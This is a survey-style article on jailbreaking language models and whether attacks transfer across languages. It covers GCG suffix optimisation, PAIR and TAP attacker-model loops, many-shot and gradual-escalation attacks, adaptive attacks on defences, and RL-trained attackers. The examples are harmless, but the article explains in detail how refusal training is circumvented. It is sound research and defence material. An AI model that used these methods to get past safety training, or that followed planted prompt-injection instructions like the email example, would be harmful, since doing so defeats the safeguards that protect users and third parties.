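# Prompt-Based and Reinforcement-Learning Jailbreaks, and Whether They Work Across Languages

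## Jailbreaks, refusal training and the meaning of transfer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or with breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in 2022. Researchers have since studied jailbreaks written by hand, found by a search program, or generated by a second language model trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score).

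Most of that research used English, but the models answer in many languages, so it matters whether an attack developed in English still works in Korean or Swahili. The question has several versions because each part of an attack can be in a different language.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model's refusals come mainly from the later stages of its training. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes the usual order of training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of internet text, much of it low quality. Developers then train it on a small set of well-written assistant replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Next, people compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and the developers train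 a separate reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These last two steps are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Safety training mostly uses the same method. Developers include harmful requests among the prompts and treat a refusal, or some other harmless reply, as the better answer. Some variants have no separate reward model, but according to *SG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for how far safety training generalises, they all keep raising the probability of the replies with higher preference scores. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues write in *HarmBench* (2024) that the result is often a model that identifies a request as harmful and refuses it.

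Refusal training works fairly well on plain English requests. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) gave six models 200 harmful requests without any attack text. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 4% of the English requests and Claude Sonnet 4 to 6%. On a second set of 520 requests, both stayed below 0.5%. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B did worse, giving unsafe replies to 13.5% of the first set.

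Refusal of this kind is a learned tendency. Nothing in the procedure installs a check that every input must pass. Training shifts probabilities on the examples that developers thought to include, and what the model does with an input unlike those examples depends on how the tendency generalises. (Some researchers look for it inside the model, as a refusal direction: a direction in the internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ.)

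Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write an input that makes the first two aims conflict with safety. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand and answer some inputs that look nothing like anything it learned to refuse. The clearest example was text in a computer encoding, which GPT-4 could read, presumably because it had seen such text on the internet. GPT-4 often answered harmful requests written this way. Wei and colleagues tested each idea by designing new attacks around it, and the attacks worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This is decent evidence that both weaknesses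 existed in the models of early 2023, but it does not show how much each contributes to any given jailbreak.

The mismatch explanation fits language closely. A model learns its languages in pre-training, but safety training has focused mainly on English, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). NIST lists translation into a less common language among the changes that may take a prompt outside the safety training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not carry over reliably to other languages.

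Attacks that exploit competing objectives may work less well in languages with less training text. They depend on the model following instructions well, and Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that models do this less reliably in those languages. A given attack therefore may not work best in a language where plain refusal is weak.

Developers can widen the safety training, but simply adding more safety feedback often makes a model refuse too much and become less useful, according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. Wei and colleagues also don't expect larger models alone to solve the problem, since a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

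### The parts of an attack and the measure of success

The target model is the model under attack. The request is the harmful question or task on its own, and the wrapper is any text the attacker puts around or after it. Wei and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which the attacker wants an answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. A jailbreak doesn't always need a wrapper. Deng and colleagues also count it as a jailbreak when someone simply asks a harmful question in a language where refusal is weak, even if that person never meant to get around anything.

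A person, a model or a fixed rule then judges whether the reply gives harmful help, and the judge's errors can differ between languages. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included replies showing that the model had not understood the prompt. The unclear cases matter more in comparisons across languages, because the model may fail to understand an attack rather than refuse it.

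The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge records a success, under a stated number of attempts. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for one harmful behaviour, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the behaviour the attacker wants, *g* is the attack method, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the N inputs the method produces. The target model *f* answers each input with a reply of *T* tokens, and the judge *c* returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing *T* shifted success rates by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges of earlier work, so they fixed it at 512 tokens.

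The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find short suffixes that act as wrappers. The best single suffix they report succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. When they tried several suffixes and counted a request as broken if any worked, the figure rose to 46.9%.

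Three sets of requests recur in this research:

- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, consists of harmful instructions in English on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and discrimination; the original paper gives their number as 500, while later work, including that of Atil and colleagues, counts 520.
- The standard subset of HarmBench has 200 self-contained requests, out of 510 in the full benchmark.
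- MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues assembled from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, has 315 English requests and translations by native speakers into nine other languages.

Success rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe replies to 13.5% of plain English requests from HarmBench but only 3.65% of those from AdvBench.

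Researchers usually group languages by resource level, meaning how much text in the language is available for training. Deng and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages with a share above 1% are high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese in their tests), those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai), and those below 0.1% are low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese). Bengali is low-resource even though it has, by their figure, 285 million native speakers. Resource level is only a proxy for the amount of safety training in a language, which developers seldom publish.

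### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the restrictions that the developer placed on the model's outputs. In prompt injection, which is easily confused with jailbreaking, a third party hijacks a model working for someone else by planting instructions in text that the model reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing improper and is the likely victim. NIST likewise distinguishes attacks by the primary user from attacks by a third party, which it calls indirect prompt injection.

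In practice, people do not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and his post *Adversarial Machine Learning* criticized an earlier NIST report for classifying one as a type of the other. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include user prompts that make a model generate harmful content. Under that definition, jailbreaks are part of the category that OWASP again ranked as the top risk for applications built on language models in August 2026, as SC Media reported in *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026).

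### Four things that can change language

As a harmless example, suppose a publisher of detective novels trains its chatbot never to reveal an ending. The request is a question about who the murderer is in a certain book, and the wrapper is a sentence in which the user claims to have finished the book already. In English, the chatbot refuses the question alone but answers it when the user adds the claim. Someone then reports that the attack transfers to Swahili.

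This could mean that the user asked the question in Swahili and left the claim in English. If the chatbot names the murderer, the English claim still works with a question in another language, but the test wouldn't show whether a Swahili claim would work too. Deng and colleagues ran this type of test by adding an English wrapper from a public website to their translated requests. It mimics an attacker who finds a wrapper online and runs the question through a translation service.

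The user may instead have translated the claim. Success then suggests that the sentence works through its meaning, since the English words are gone. Some wrappers are easier to translate than others. A cover story can be told in Swahili, but a string of characters that a search program chose for its effect on one model may have no meaning to translate. Other attacks fall in between. One that Atil and colleagues tested turns the request into a logical expression, and for other languages they translated the names inside the expression but kept its form.

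The reply can also be in a different language from the prompt. The chatbot might read an English question with an English claim and name the murderer in Swahili, either because the user asked for Swahili or because the model drifted into it. Here "transfers" means that the chatbot still gives away the ending when it replies in the other language. There is some reason to treat the language of the reply separately from that of the input. In experiments with encoded text, Wei and colleagues found that encoding the input mattered more than encoding the output, but that doing both had the strongest effect. They inferred that the part of the reply already written helps to determine whether the model refuses. Atil and colleagues observed drift in practice, with GPT-4o mixing languages in some of its unsafe replies to Turkish prompts.

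The last possibility is an attacker that learns. Somebody could train a second model, with practice only in English, to write claims that get endings out of the chatbot. NIST describes the general arrangement, in which a judge scores the target's replies and the score serves as the reward for training the attacker. Saying that this attack transfers to Swahili should mean that the attacker model can, without further training, write Swahili claims that work. Translating its English claims is a weaker test, because it shows only whether those particular wrappers still work in translation. The distinction does not apply to a fixed, handwritten wrapper, which has no training text.

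Success in one of these senses does not imply success in another. A test entirely in Swahili changes the request, the wrapper and probably the reply at once, so a failure could come from any of them. If the test succeeds, but the chatbot would have named the murderer in answer to the plain Swahili question, the claim contributed nothing. The useful measure is therefore the lift, which is the success rate with the attack minus the rate for the plain request in the same language.

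### Transfer across requests and across models

In much of the literature, "transfer" means transfer between models rather than languages. NIST calls an attack universal if it works on a range of separate requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one on which the attacker found it. In the detective example, even with every prompt in English, a universal claim would work for every novel in the catalogue, and a transferable one would also work on a rival publisher's chatbot.

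Zou and colleagues measured transfer to new requests and to new models. They searched for a suffix that worked on 25 requests against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and then tried it on 100 new requests, succeeding on 98% of them. The same procedure on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84%. Results varied much more across other models. Suffixes tuned on open models, with several tries per request, succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. An attack that transfers well to new requests can therefore fail almost completely on a new model, and there is no reason to expect either kind of transfer to predict how well it works in a new language.

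Experiments across languages often mix the different kinds of transfer. Atil and colleagues, for example, applied a wrapper optimised for GPT-4o to all six of their models in ten languages. Using it on Llama in Korean changes both the model and the language, so either change could explain a low success rate. Comparing the Korean result with the English result for the same Llama model helps separate the two effects.

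## Jailbreaks built from prompts

How well a jailbreak transfers to another language depends partly on what it consists of. Prompt-based jailbreaks fall into roughly five families, which differ in what the attacker changes, what feedback they use and how much access to the target model they need.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Feedback during the attack | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
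| Hand-written framing | The role, story or rules around the request | None, once the wrapper exists | Ordinary chat |
| Token optimisation | A short string of tokens after the request | The probability of a chosen opening to the reply | The weights of the target or of a stand-in model |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | The whole prompt | The target's replies and a judge's scores | Ordinary chat |
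| In-context examples | Invented dialogues placed before the request | None | Chat that accepts very long inputs |
| Gradual escalation | The course of a conversation | Each reply | Chat with several turns |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. At the two black-box levels, the attacker can only send prompts, and gets back either the probabilities of the possible next tokens or just the finished text. Users of commercial chatbots usually get just the text.

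### Hand-written framing

People found the earliest jailbreaks by trying different ways to frame a request. They gave the model a character to play, claimed a respectable purpose such as research, or set rules for its reply.

Wei and colleagues isolated two of the ingredients on GPT-4. One wrapper told the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the harmful answers stopped. Another wrapper had rules against the words models usually use to refuse. When the researchers reversed those rules, GPT-4 gave no restricted answer to any request in the test set. The effect therefore depended on the wrappers' instructions, not just on the extra text.

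A fixed wrapper stays the same when developers train models to resist it, and its success varies widely between models. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried ten of the most popular templates from a public website. On average, a template succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna (an open model with little safety training), 20% of those to GPT-3.5 and 3% of those to GPT-4. None worked on Llama 2 or on either of two Claude models. They had picked the most successful templates, so a typical one would presumably have done worse. Old wrappers may still be useful in combination with other techniques, though. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination differs more from anything in its safety training.

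Prompt-based jailbreaks are tied to a language by their wording. A role or a claimed purpose is an idea, so it should survive a competent translation if the model follows instructions well in the new language. A rule against certain words is more likely to fail. If the rule forbids English apologies and the model replies in Swahili, it can obey the rule and still refuse. To adapt the rule, a translator would have to know how the model phrases refusals in Swahili. These are inferences from how the wrappers work.

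### Token optimisation

The automated search that Zou and colleagues used to find their suffixes is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the request *x* as it is and looks for a suffix *s* that makes the target likely to begin its reply with a chosen agreeable opening *y*. The search minimises the loss

$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

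where *y*₁ to *y*ₕ are the H tokens of the opening. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 6.9 when the model would produce the opening one time in a thousand, about 0.7 when it would do so half the time, and zero when the opening is certain. For the chatbot that must not reveal the endings of detective novels, *y* could be "Certainly, the murderer in that book is".

The search is hard because tokens are discrete. A program can't change a token slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. GCG gets around this by using gradients to estimate how much the loss would fall if a given token replaced the current one. It shortlists promising replacements for every position in the suffix, tests a random sample of them by running the model, keeps the best single replacement and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but chose one position in advance and tried replacements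 only there. When the task was to make a model output an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening rather than a complete harmful answer because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and any one of them would fit only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that worked for all requests. If they had aimed only at the first word of agreement, the suffix might have changed the subject and made the model agree to tell a joke. So they chose an opening that restates the request, expecting a model that began this way to continue with the answer.

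The opening is still only a proxy for harmful help, because L(s) does not depend on what comes after it. A model can open with agreement and then refuse in the next sentence. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, saw this often enough to make it a separate category of failure. They also found that when they wrote the agreeable opening into the model's reply themselves, adding a GCG suffix still produced more jailbreaks than adding meaningless filler, so the suffix must do more than produce the opening. A later section covers the internal explanations.

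A second proxy in early scoring was the absence of typical refusal phrases, such as apologies. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), like the work of Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of such phrases in English. A refusal written entirely in Korean contains none of them, so the rule would score it as a jailbreak.

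Later work has found GCG less dependable than its first results suggested. Ben-Tov and colleagues produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each optimised on one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, so the result of any single run depends partly on luck. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable", because small changes in wording cause large and unpredictable changes in the model's behaviour. They generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

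GCG is tied to a language through the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens), the requests used in the search and the chosen opening. A suffix has no meaning to translate, so an attacker would add it unchanged to a Korean request. It would probably lose some effect, because the search tuned it alongside English requests and towards an English opening. The method should transfer more easily than the suffixes it produces, since anyone with the weights could run the search again with a Korean opening while knowing hardly any Korean. Progress might be slower in a language that the tokeniser cuts into many small pieces, because the search would have to make a longer sequence of tokens likely for the same opening. All of this is inferred from the objective and would need testing.

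### Rewriting by an attacker model

A GCG search sends around 256,000 queries to the model for each request, and the result looks like gibberish. Chao and colleagues wanted the readability of a hand-written jailbreak without the human labour. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), sets a second language model to write the prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a prompt intended to obtain the forbidden answer.
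2. The target model replies. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. A judge scores the prompt and reply together.
4. If the attempt failed, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker model, which assesses what to improve and writes a revised prompt.

The loop ends when the judge records a success or the attempts run out. The attacker's instructions direct it to use logical argument, appeals to authority or role play, so it automates much of what people were already doing by hand. It learns only within the conversation, and its weights never change. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which do keep what they have learned.

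Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 requests. It succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. The average number of queries per success ranged from 10 to 56, depending on the model. The success rates are probably too low, because the judge, Meta's classifier Llama Guard, missed many real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks, but they chose it because it wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies. GPT-4 missed only 7% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies.

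PAIR follows a single line of revision, so a poor early idea can use up all the allowed queries. Chao and colleagues dealt with this by running many short conversations in parallel. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker model writes several variations of every remaining prompt in each round. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target. It then scores the target's replies to the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

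Mehrotra and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributes, using 50 requests with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. With one variation per round instead of several, success fell to 48%, even though they ran this version many times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Without the check that removes off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. They explain that the tree keeps only a limited number of prompts, so off-topic ones can push out useful ones. On the same target and requests, PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1 queries.

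Readable prompts also transferred to other models better than suffixes did. Of 42 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, but only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. GCG suffixes found on Vicuna failed on GPT-4 in all 50 cases. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, or that text without natural meaning is less likely to transfer. The second explanation would matter for languages too, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

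All these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, and they need careful reading even as a record of those models. For example, Mehrotra and colleagues give GCG a 54% success rate against Llama 2, a figure they took from Chao and colleagues. The July 2024 version of Chao and colleagues' paper gives 2%, using a different set of requests and a different judge.

There is also a question of whether the answers are any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way to check this without judging dangerous material. They instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics, used jailbreaks to get past the refusal, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

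$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

where the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. Before the refusal instruction, the model solved 93.9% of a set of school problems. PAIR's tax on these problems was 91%, which means that only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct. Simply countermanding the instruction to refuse cost no accuracy, so the damage came from the attack and not from the refusal instruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a less extreme result. Nikolić and colleagues reworded problems with violent vocabulary so that its existing safety training made it refuse them. PAIR and TAP obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and the attacks they tested on it lowered accuracy by up to 26%. Across attacks, they found no clear relation between the success rate and the tax.

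To work in Swahili, PAIR needs an attacker model that can write persuasive Swahili and identify why a Swahili reply fell short, and a judge that can score that reply. TAP also needs an evaluator that can detect when a Swahili prompt has drifted off topic. A weakness in any of these models would make the search less effective. But the attacker can adapt to the target's replies, which a fixed, translated wrapper cannot do. The procedure should therefore transfer better than any particular prompt it produces, at least in languages the attacker model writes well, though this too is an inference.

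### Examples and long conversations

Language models pick up patterns from their input, which is called in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then placing the real request at the end. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, describes tests with up to 256 such dialogues. The paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), reports that the effect follows a power law up to hundreds of dialogues.

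The power law concerns a quantity much like GCG's loss, the negative log-probability of the reply that the attacker wants. In its simplest form, with *n* examples,

$$-\log p(\text{reply} \mid n\ \text{examples}) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and *α* are positive constants for a given model and task. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the loss by the same fraction, so there is no threshold at which the attack suddenly starts to work. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, and notes that the attack had worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

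In later tests in *PANDAS* (2025), adding more examples to a many-shot prompt did not always make the attack more effective, and results for the same model varied a great deal between sets of requests. One suggested reason is that developers had by then trained some of the models to resist long-context attacks, perhaps with a particular number of examples. Researchers disagree more about why the attack works than about whether it does. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) draws on work that treats in-context learning as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which the examples shift the model's behaviour much as training on them would. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, many-shot prompts got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions it had been instructed to refuse, but the model largely kept its accuracy when they worked.

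An attacker can translate the examples, since the attack does not depend on a special phrase surviving translation. It is less clear what pattern the model learns from them. English examples might help with a request in Bengali if the model learns "this assistant answers everything", but they might not if it learns something narrower, such as "this assistant answers English questions of this kind". Languages that take more tokens per sentence would also leave room for fewer examples. The power law does not predict any of this, because it describes the effect of the number of examples, not their language.

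In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads the attack over a real conversation, starting with something the model will readily discuss and moving towards the forbidden request. Each message is adjusted to the model's last reply. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) explains the weakness with both mechanisms proposed by Wei and colleagues. The model has learned to follow instructions from turn to turn, which can compete with refusing, and safety training at the time contained few multi-turn dialogues. The second explanation may be out of date, since developers can add such dialogues. The attack relies on the fluency of the attacker, who may be a person or a model. The attacker could also change language partway through, so a test of transfer across languages would have to fix the language of every turn, not only the final request.

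### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many developers tested their defences against fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or against general-purpose search programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that such tests reveal little about how a defence performs against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and chose a suitable attack for each from four types: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search using a language model to mutate prompts, and human testing. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

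Only two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised protective text to the prompt. On HarmBench requests, it failed against 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of the gradient attacks. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist, failed against every reinforcement-learning attack. Most of the other ten were defences against prompt injection. One of them, MetaSecAlign, allowed 2% of attacks in a fixed test and 96% in the adaptive one. The general lesson about testing therefore draws on all 12 defences, but the direct evidence on jailbreak defences comes mainly from two.

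Nasr and colleagues chose not to limit computing power tightly, so their results show that attackers can break these defences, but not how little computing power they need. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automatic judge is itself a model, and an optimiser may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of breaking the target's defences. On a selected subset of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human testers 100%, although the human figure pools the efforts of a competition with more than 500 participants.

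The same reasoning applies in other languages. A model that resists a fixed list of jailbreaks translated into Korean could still be easy for someone to break by reading its Korean refusals and trying something else.

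## Jailbreaks found by reinforcement learning

The attacker models in PAIR and TAP keep nothing from one request to the next, but reinforcement learning (RL) trains the attacker model. The attacker makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well, so it can apply some of what it learned to a request it has never seen.

### The attack as a learning problem

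Suppose someone trains an attacker to make the detective publisher's chatbot reveal endings. The state is everything that determines what happens next, including the conversation so far and the chatbot's weights. The attacker can't see the weights, so it relies on an observation, such as the chatbot's last reply. An action is the attacker's next move, such as sending a new claim about having read the book. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The attacker receives a reward after each action, perhaps 1 if the chatbot names the murderer and 0 if it doesn't. An episode is one attempt, which lasts until the attacker succeeds or reaches a step limit.

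Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

*θ* is the adjustable parameters of the policy *π*, *T* is the number of steps and *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*. The expectation averages over the requests, the attacker's random choices and the target's varying replies. Many implementations also weight later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

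Unlike GCG, RL doesn't need the target's weights, as the derivation by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, makes clear. For an episode with a single step, the direction in which to adjust the policy is approximately

$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} r(x'_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x'_i\mid x_i)$$

where *xᵢ* is a request, *x′ᵢ* is the attack that the policy produced for it, and *b* is the number of attempts in the batch. The gradient involves only the attacker's own probabilities. The target contributes nothing except the reply that earns the reward *r*, so black-box access is enough.

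Several of the attackers below use a refinement called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, replaces the raw reward. If one claim out of four gets the murderer's name, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training then makes the successful claim more likely and the failed ones less likely. If the chatbot refuses all four, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

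When the target nearly always refuses, the main difficulty with a binary reward is that nearly every attempt gets the same score. A graded reward can distinguish between failures, for example by giving partial credit to a reply that discusses the plot. But it can also train the attacker to elicit replies that earn partial credit and never reveal the ending.

### What the training changes

Researchers have applied RL to two parts of the attack. In one design, a small policy chooses from a list of possible edits to a prompt, and a separate helper model writes the edited prompt. Training changes the policy but not the helper. In the other design, the policy is a language model that writes the attack itself, and training changes its weights.

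The second design goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues trained one language model to provoke another. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They rewarded the attacking model using a classifier that detected toxic replies, according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026). Later researchers gave the attacker a specific goal for each attempt, added rewards for variety, and extended the attacks to conversations with several turns.

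The small policy takes little computing power to train, but it can do only what its menu and helper allow. A trained language model can in principle write anything, but it needs much more computing power. In a new language, the small policy would depend mostly on its helper's command of that language, and the trained model on its own.

### Which parts of the method matter

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested which design choices make the small-policy approach work. Their policy chooses among five edits to a jailbreak template, such as lengthening it, rephrasing it or combining it with another. A helper model without safety training makes the edit, and the program puts harmful requests into the new template and sends them to the target. The first templates are hand-written jailbreaks, and the program adds edited versions that succeed to the pool. The main tests used 20 AdvBench requests,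 four open models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, and five training runs per setting with different random seeds.

The researchers scored each reply by converting it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing it with the embedding of a reference answer from a Vicuna model. A reply counted as a success if the similarity was at least 0.7 and the reply contained no words from a list of refusal words. The graded reward was based on the similarity itself, and the binary reward on whether the similarity reached the threshold.

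| Target model | Plain requests | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.75% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Measured success rose on every model, by almost 47 percentage points on Qwen3 and about 10 on the larger Llama. These increases are a form of lift over plain requests, so they combine the effects of the hand-written templates, the helper's edits and the learned choice between edits. A comparison with an attacker that picked edits at random from the same menu would better isolate what the learning adds.

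Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that graded rewards and longer episodes contribute most to success, but their results support this only for some targets. The graded reward had higher averages on both Llama models, but its confidence intervals overlap with those of the binary reward. The binary reward did better on Qwen3 and Tiny-aya, where the intervals do not overlap.

The results with guard models fit the claim better. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues used a guard model to screen both the prompts and the target's replies, the graded reward did better in every combination they tried. They suggest that a binary reward gives too little feedback when most attempts end in refusal. That makes sense for a target with two extra filters, but it's a less convincing explanation of the differences between unguarded models, because Qwen3 answered fewer of the plain requests than the larger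 Llama did and the binary reward still worked better against it, though the intervals for plain requests are wide.

Longer episodes didn't improve the attack on every model either. Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 50 steps. Attacks succeeded more often against the Llama models in longer episodes and against Qwen3 in the shortest ones, while length made almost no difference for Tiny-aya. A longer episode allows more edits, but it also makes it harder to tell which edit led to a success.

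Some other findings are more consistent across targets. Doubling the number of available edits to ten made the attacker worse, probably because it had more options to explore with the same amount of practice. One of the new edits asked for an answer in another language followed by an English translation. Training on 5 requests gave poor results, but training on all 520 in AdvBench was worse than training on 20. A bonus for high similarity didn't help, and switching to a very different learning algorithm changed little. As Mohammedalamen and colleagues argue, the set-up of the problem seems to matter more than the algorithm, though the best set-up depends on the target. They varied the components one at a time, so a combination could behave differently.

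These results depend on a measure of success that has several weaknesses. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Vicuna reference answers may be refusals, which would inflate the success rates. They also define the rewards differently in the main text and the appendix. In the appendix, the binary reward checks for refusal words as well as similarity, so the attacker is trained on almost the same measure that is later used to evaluate it. One definition of the graded reward averages over the requests, while the other depends on the single best reply.

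Their one printed example of a success shows how loose the measure can be. A request about children and firearms eventually drew a reply with a similarity of 0.93, far above the threshold, but the reply advised parents to check local laws, find a qualified instructor and store guns safely. The target had stopped refusing, but its help was probably not harmful.

### Training attackers and defenders together

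Once an attacker trained against a fixed target has found one weakness that works, it gains little by looking for another. Self-play changes this by training the defender at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used an unusually large amount of computing power, roughly as much as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

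In a typical round, the defender has an ordinary task, such as searching the web. The system chooses a place where a realistic attacker could insert text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and study the results before it submits a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering something an outsider couldn't reach, GPT-Red earns nothing. Otherwise GPT-Red earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both models then learn from the round.

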